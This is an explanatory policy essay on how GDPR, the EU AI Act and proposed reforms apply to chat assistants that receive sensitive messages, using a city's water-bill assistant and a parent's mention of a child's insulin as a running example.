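The 60 days are an outer limit, since both American rules require notice without unreasonable delay. If somebody stole the whole water bill message with its card number unmasked, a European city would normally have to tell its acquirer first and the data protection authority within three days. The GDPR lets the city send information in stages, so it doesn't need the full facts by then. The city's provider must report breaches to it without undue delay, and the contract should set a deadline in hours.

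The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may change. EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, also proposed limiting reports to breaches likely to cause a high risk. The note records that earlier drafts had kept 72 hours because authorities need to hear early about breaches of highly sensitive data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, so 72 hours remains the law. Under the governments' plan, regulators would probably never hear about most small incidents involving chat logs.

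Finally, staff remove the data from every place it has reached:

- **Logs.** They delete the message, or only the health detail if the message is a record, along with any copies in review samples and support tickets.
- **Backups.** Editing one message inside a backup is rarely practical. The city lets the backup expire on schedule and keeps a list of reference numbers, so that it can delete the messages again if it ever restores the backup.
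- **Memory.** An assistant with memory may have stored the fact in different words.
- **Analytics.** Page titles and web addresses can contain a chat's subject.
- **The provider.** Staff ask for deletion and written confirmation, unless the provider stores nothing.

Memory is the easiest to overlook. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 766 of their donors. Users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of them. The researchers' classifier found health disclosures in 41% of the entries, although most of these were facts such as age or occupation, and it separately rated only 18% of all entries as posing any privacy risk. ChatGPT also turned passing symptoms into standing facts about the user. A search for "insulin" might therefore miss an entry saying that the user has a diabetic child. The city's assistant has no free-form memory, but a company whose assistant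 has one needs to search by meaning as well as by keyword.

In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner reviews a 2026 report on the trackers that AI assistants load. According to the report, ChatGPT and Claude sent chat addresses, page titles or topics to companies such as Google and Meta, but not the chats themselves. A title such as "Son's insulin and water bill" reveals the son's illness, so the city should give every chat the same title and keep advertising trackers off the page.

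### Chats that became public

The best-known exposures of chats involved sharing features. In June 2025 reporters found that people using Meta's new AI app had published questions about their health and legal troubles to its public "Discover" feed, some apparently without realising it. On 30 July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google searches turned up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, whose users had ticked a box that made them discoverable. OpenAI removed the option within days, but a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats, according to 404 Media. In August Forbes counted more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok in Google's results.

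A year later, shared Claude chats also turned up in search results. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports that Reddit users showed how to find at least 200 conversations through Google. Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, writes of thousands, but people actually counted the lower number. InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), citing the BBC, reports Anthropic's reply that users decide whether to share and that nobody can guess a link. The share button warned that anyone with the link could read the chat, but it didn't mention search engines. The chats disappeared from Google, but similar ones had also appeared in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and people had saved copies.

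Anthropic's reply is accurate but doesn't answer the complaint. Someone who sends a link to a sister hasn't chosen to share it with a search engine. The city's assistant can do without a share button, since residents can copy the text. A deployer that needs one should require a login to open the link and add the "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list a page. The deployer must not also block search engines from reading the page, because then they can't read the instruction.

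Chats can be exposed even if the deployer never shares them. In June 2025 two security researchers got into McHire, the system behind McDonald's recruitment chatbot, run by the software company Paradox, through an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". They could have reached up to 64 million applicants' records, though they opened only a handful. Better detection of sensitive text would have done little to limit the exposure. The damage a thief could have done depended mostly on how many old records the company had kept.

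### Reopening the impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The organisation must review it at least when the risk changes. For a chat assistant that happens often, and mostly through changes that look technical. The city should reopen its assessment when:

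- a new model fails any threshold, or the provider changes its retention or training terms
- the assistant gains memory, file uploads, a new language or access to another council system
- real chats contain far more sensitive data than the assessment assumed
- an incident reveals a copy of the data that nobody had listed

Correcting a typing error or replacing a server with an identical one needs only a dated note. If the review finds a high risk that the city can't reduce, the city must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

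The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a standard template for data protection impact assessments in April. Organisations may use their own method, but the EDPB (2026) describes the template as a minimum that they should always document. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) includes a version log with the history of changes. An auditor can compare that log with the provider's list of model releases. If the model has changed four times and the assessment never has, either the organisation can show that someone decided each time that the risk was the same, or nobody checked.

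An auditor should also ask for:

1. The test set, the thresholds with the date on which the city set them, and the results of every run, including failures.
2. The breach register, with reasons for each decision not to report.
3. The provider's contract and the account's current settings, which may differ.
4. The record of who opened conversations during the past month.
5. The oldest message in each log and backup.

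The fifth request takes minutes and is hard to prepare for. If the policy requires deletion after one day and the oldest message is from last spring, the auditor has found either a fault in the deletion software or a copy that the policy doesn't cover. The auditor should then type an invented message into the live assistant, return after the deletion date, and watch staff search for it.

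## Whether the rules should attach to something other than purpose

An organisation can pass all the auditor's checks and still have made most of its decisions after the messages arrived, because it couldn't make them earlier. Some lawyers and legislators conclude that the rules should change. They disagree about whether to extend purpose limitation, relax it for AI, or attach the law to something else, such as the system, the use or the recipient. A few critics would rather change the product. Several of these proposals would change nothing for the parent's message about the insulin and the water bill, which makes it a useful test.

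### Extending purpose limitation to trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want more purpose limitation. In their example, a university hospital trains a model to predict conditions such as depression from patients' voices. The patients volunteered their recordings to improve treatment, and both the recordings and the model are anonymous. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on people who phone its hotline. The GDPR wouldn't stop the sale, because it doesn't cover anonymous data. It would cover the insurer's use of the model on a caller, but callers who refuse consent may get no insurance.

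Two rules would close this gap. Under the first, companies could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. Under the second, developers would have to register with a supervisory authority any model that lends itself to high-risk reuse, even if its first use is harmless.

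The proposal protects people whom data protection law tends to miss. The insurer's callers, for example, never gave the hospital any data, so they have no say over what the hospital does with the model.

The proposal would change nothing when the parent writes to the city. It would matter if someone later used residents' chats to train a model that predicts who will fall behind on bills. The city might use that model to offer help, but a lender couldn't buy it, even if the training data contained no names.

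Rules that depend on a known purpose are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because people wrote its training text for millions of different reasons. A strict reading of the rules would allow the model to do almost nothing, while a purpose as broad as "answering questions" would allow almost anything. A defender can reply that the rules would work well for the narrower models that companies build on top of general ones, often from a single traceable source such as a support desk's chats. That is a good reason to adopt the rules for those models, but it mostly doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

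### Loosening the rules for AI

The European Commission took the opposite approach on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The AI Act changes are already law, but the GDPR changes are not. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own version of the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/26). The table's account of the Council's text follows Cornelißen (2026), *Daten-Omnibus*.

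| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for developing and operating AI | Article 88c allows legitimate interests, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests weigh more | Article 88bis allows legitimate interests, and the weighing of interests remains |
| Safeguards | Minimisation when choosing sources and training, more transparency, and an unconditional right to object | Safeguards in general terms, and the GDPR's existing right to object, whatever the legal basis |
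| Special category data | An Article 9 exception for developers who try to avoid collecting such data; they must remove what they find, unless that takes disproportionate effort | An Article 9 exception for incidental leftovers in training data; companies must delete what they find |
| If deletion fails | Keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties | The same, where deletion isn't technically possible |

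Under the Commission's version of the right to object, a company would have to stop when a person objected, whereas the GDPR's existing right lets the company continue if it has compelling reasons.

Member states reached this text after several reversals. In April they rejected Article 88c, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it in February on condition that it included safeguards, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. By 21 May a new draft again suggested that AI could rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes that draft as moving most of what remained into explanatory recitals and guidance. The binding article returned in the autumn.

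The industry's case for reform rests on legal certainty. Companies already rely on legitimate interests to train models, but nobody can be sure that every regulator or court will accept this. The German law firm Noerr warned in *Digital omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026) that failing to reform the GDPR could have significant effects on the AI sector. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus* (2026), called the package "a necessary first step" but complained that it left the rules that matter most to AI businesses largely intact. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that companies invest where people can depend on the protections, so weaker rules may not make Europe more competitive.

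noyb objects that the Council's text would let AI companies' interests prevail automatically, including over people who were never their customers and over chats typed years ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". The charge of automatic lawfulness goes too far if Cornelißen is right that companies must still weigh their interests against people's rights. A more careful version comes from teachers' unions. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), responding to a leaked draft, argues that an express mention of AI would tilt the weighing in companies' favour by implying that legislators consider such processing valuable. The unions also say that governments dropped the Commission's protections on children, minimisation, transparency and objection.

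The exception for leftovers also has a weakness, because companies can delete only what they find, and even good detectors miss many health details. It is hard to call health data in ChatGPT's logs incidental when so many people ask it about their health.

Almost none of this would help the city, which can't rely on legitimate interests for its tasks. The mention of insulin isn't leftover training data either. If the parent typed the same words into a consumer chatbot, the company would have a firmer legal basis for training on them.

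Parliament has not yet taken a position. A June draft from two of its committees largely kept the existing safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects a decision in February and reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, whereas noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be right, because the vote was on the whole package and Germany's reported complaints were mostly about other parts of it.

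### Regulating the general-purpose system

The EU's AI Act already has some rules that don't depend on purpose. Most of its duties fall on high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. But the Act also has a separate tier for general-purpose models, whose providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

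If an organisation changes a general assistant's intended purpose so that the assistant becomes high-risk, the Act treats the organisation, instead of the original company, as the provider and gives it the provider's duties. The original company must cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The city could become the provider through a small change in what it lets the assistant do with the parent's message.

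| What the assistant does | Likely status | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the medical allowance and links to the form | Not high-risk | The city, as deployer |
| Summarises the application for a caseworker | Possibly exempt as preparatory work | The city, if it set up this use |
| Decides who gets the allowance | High-risk, if the allowance counts as an essential public benefit | The city, now as provider |
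| Decides how urgently to send an ambulance to the boy | High-risk | The city, now as provider |

The city would have time to prepare. Governments proposed 2 December 2027 as the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. Cornelißen reports that the postponed deadlines took effect in July. The governments' proposal also required companies to register systems they claim are exempt.

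These provisions work when an organisation chooses the use. A parent who asks ChatGPT whether a child can manage on half a dose is also using a general assistant for something risky, but no company has declared a new purpose. The duties in the model tier don't govern what happens to the parent's words either.

Legislators could go further and regulate the assistant's features. They could require memory to be off until the user turns it on, set a maximum retention period, or make providers test whether stored details leak into unrelated messages. Such rules would reach far more people than the city's table of purposes, which covers only its own assistant, because a provider's default settings affect hundreds of millions of people. Providers would rightly object that one retention period can't suit a diary, a help desk and a hospital. The rule could instead set a default for ordinary users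 and let a hospital or a city replace it with documented settings of its own.

Under the position that governments took in March, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with exceptions such as banks and law enforcement. That arrangement suits ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the assistant and its model. A national authority would normally supervise a city's assistant built on another company's model.

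### Banning particular uses

A ban on certain uses of data doesn't require anyone to predict what people will type. In June 2026, American lawmakers proposed banning companies from selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). Such a ban would apply even to companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, and it would protect people who don't read privacy policies.

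But a company that wants to sell its other chats still has to identify the ones about health. Suppose it has a million chats to sell, 3% of which mention health, and its filter catches 77% of those. It would sell 6,900 health chats by mistake. Legislators could avoid the problem by banning the sale of all chats. The rule would then attach to the channel, and an inspector could check compliance without reading anybody's messages.

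A ban on selling the information also leaves the company free to use it. A chatbot company that runs an advertising business can still use the chat to show the parent adverts for glucose monitors. Legislators would have to ban that use separately, and lobbyists would argue that the next profitable use was different. This is a reason to combine bans with a general principle, but not much of a reason to leave the worst uses legal.

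The city has already ruled out selling and advertising, so a ban would make its contract easier to enforce but wouldn't change how it handles the message. It would instead help residents who ask a consumer chatbot the same question at home, though how much may depend on where they live. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year and describes the result as increasingly fragmented.

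### Binding whoever receives the message

A doctor's duty of confidentiality covers what a patient says, even though the doctor doesn't know before the appointment what that will be. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, built on that idea in 2016 by proposing to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries". Companies that invite people's trust and collect their data would owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a version of the duty of loyalty that would require a company to act in the best interests of the people who expose their data to it, to the extent of that exposure.

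This proposal fits a text box better than the others because the duty begins when the company receives a message, whatever it contains, so nobody has to detect a word like "insulin" first.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objection to a duty of loyalty to users. A doctor's income doesn't depend on working against the patient, but a company funded by advertising profits from users' attention and data. Its directors also owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders, and the company can't serve both groups when their interests conflict. The reply is that a statute can decide which duty comes first, just as minimum wage laws limit what directors may do for shareholders. Legislators would still have to specify which practices are disloyal, or companies and users would spend years litigating whether training on a chat serves the person who typed it.

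Loyalty to the parent also doesn't necessarily protect the son, who didn't share anything or trust anyone. Confidentiality protects him better, because a doctor keeps quiet about a patient's relatives too.

For the city, the duty would mostly give it more control over the model's provider. The city itself would be an awkward fiduciary, because it has to collect unpaid water bills from the people who confide in it, and records law may oblige it to show their messages to strangers. Applying a duty of confidentiality also requires asking what a disclosure is for. The city may pass the insulin detail to the allowances team, for example, because it helps to decide the allowance.

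A legal privilege for conversations with AI would bind courts as well as companies. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that these conversations should have protection like that of talks with a doctor or lawyer. An American court refused such protection in February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*. A fraud defendant had used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to work on his defence and then given the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to others, including the authorities. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, didn't apply either, because his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude.

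In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and held that using it didn't waive work-product protection, since she hadn't disclosed anything to her opponent. The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because she was acting as her own lawyer and the man in the other case wasn't. Her protection also depended on why she had typed the material, so the ruling in her case was based on purpose too.

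A new privilege would make chats much harder to obtain in lawsuits such as the publishers' case against OpenAI. It would also hide evidence of fraud or abuse, and could shield the company from people it had harmed. Legislators could limit both effects by giving the privilege to the user alone, with the exceptions that already apply to therapists. Even then, it would not restrict training or advertising, or prevent leaks. The parent's message to the water office wouldn't qualify under any sensible definition, because paying a bill isn't seeking confidential advice.

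### Giving up the text box

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the industry was wrong to settle on conversation as the way to use AI. They focus on people's control over their own decisions and hardly discuss data protection. They argue that a chatbot gives one confident answer where a search engine gives several sources, and that fluent conversation leads people to trust it more than they should. Their argument also bears directly on sensitive data, because they argue that users may begin with something mundane, such as homework, and slide into emotional disclosures in the same window, since the chat is continuous and feels social.

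They would build more tools that take defined inputs and produce outputs people can inspect, with sliders, structured queries or direct editing in place of a prompt. They cite Google's NotebookLM, which is built around documents the user uploads. They also want governments to favour task-specific systems when they buy technology, which a city could do without any change in the law.

If the city replaced its assistant with a bill payment page, a bin calendar and a permit form, it could settle its duties before launch, as the bookshop did. But the city would never learn about the insulin, and nobody would tell the parent about urgent help or the allowance. A form can include a question about medical needs in the household, but somebody has to think of each question beforehand, and people in trouble often don't know which form covers their problem. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that conversation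 helps some people with disabilities, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary interfaces, and they object to chat as the only option. They also exclude customer service bots from their critique, so it largely doesn't apply to the city's assistant.

The city can act on the useful half of the argument by putting the payment page, the calendar and the forms first, and offering the text box to residents whose problem doesn't fit any of them. It would then have fewer conversations, but a larger share would probably be like the parent's. The monthly number of messages with health details might fall while their percentage of all messages rose, and an auditor who looked only at the percentage would think the city was doing worse.
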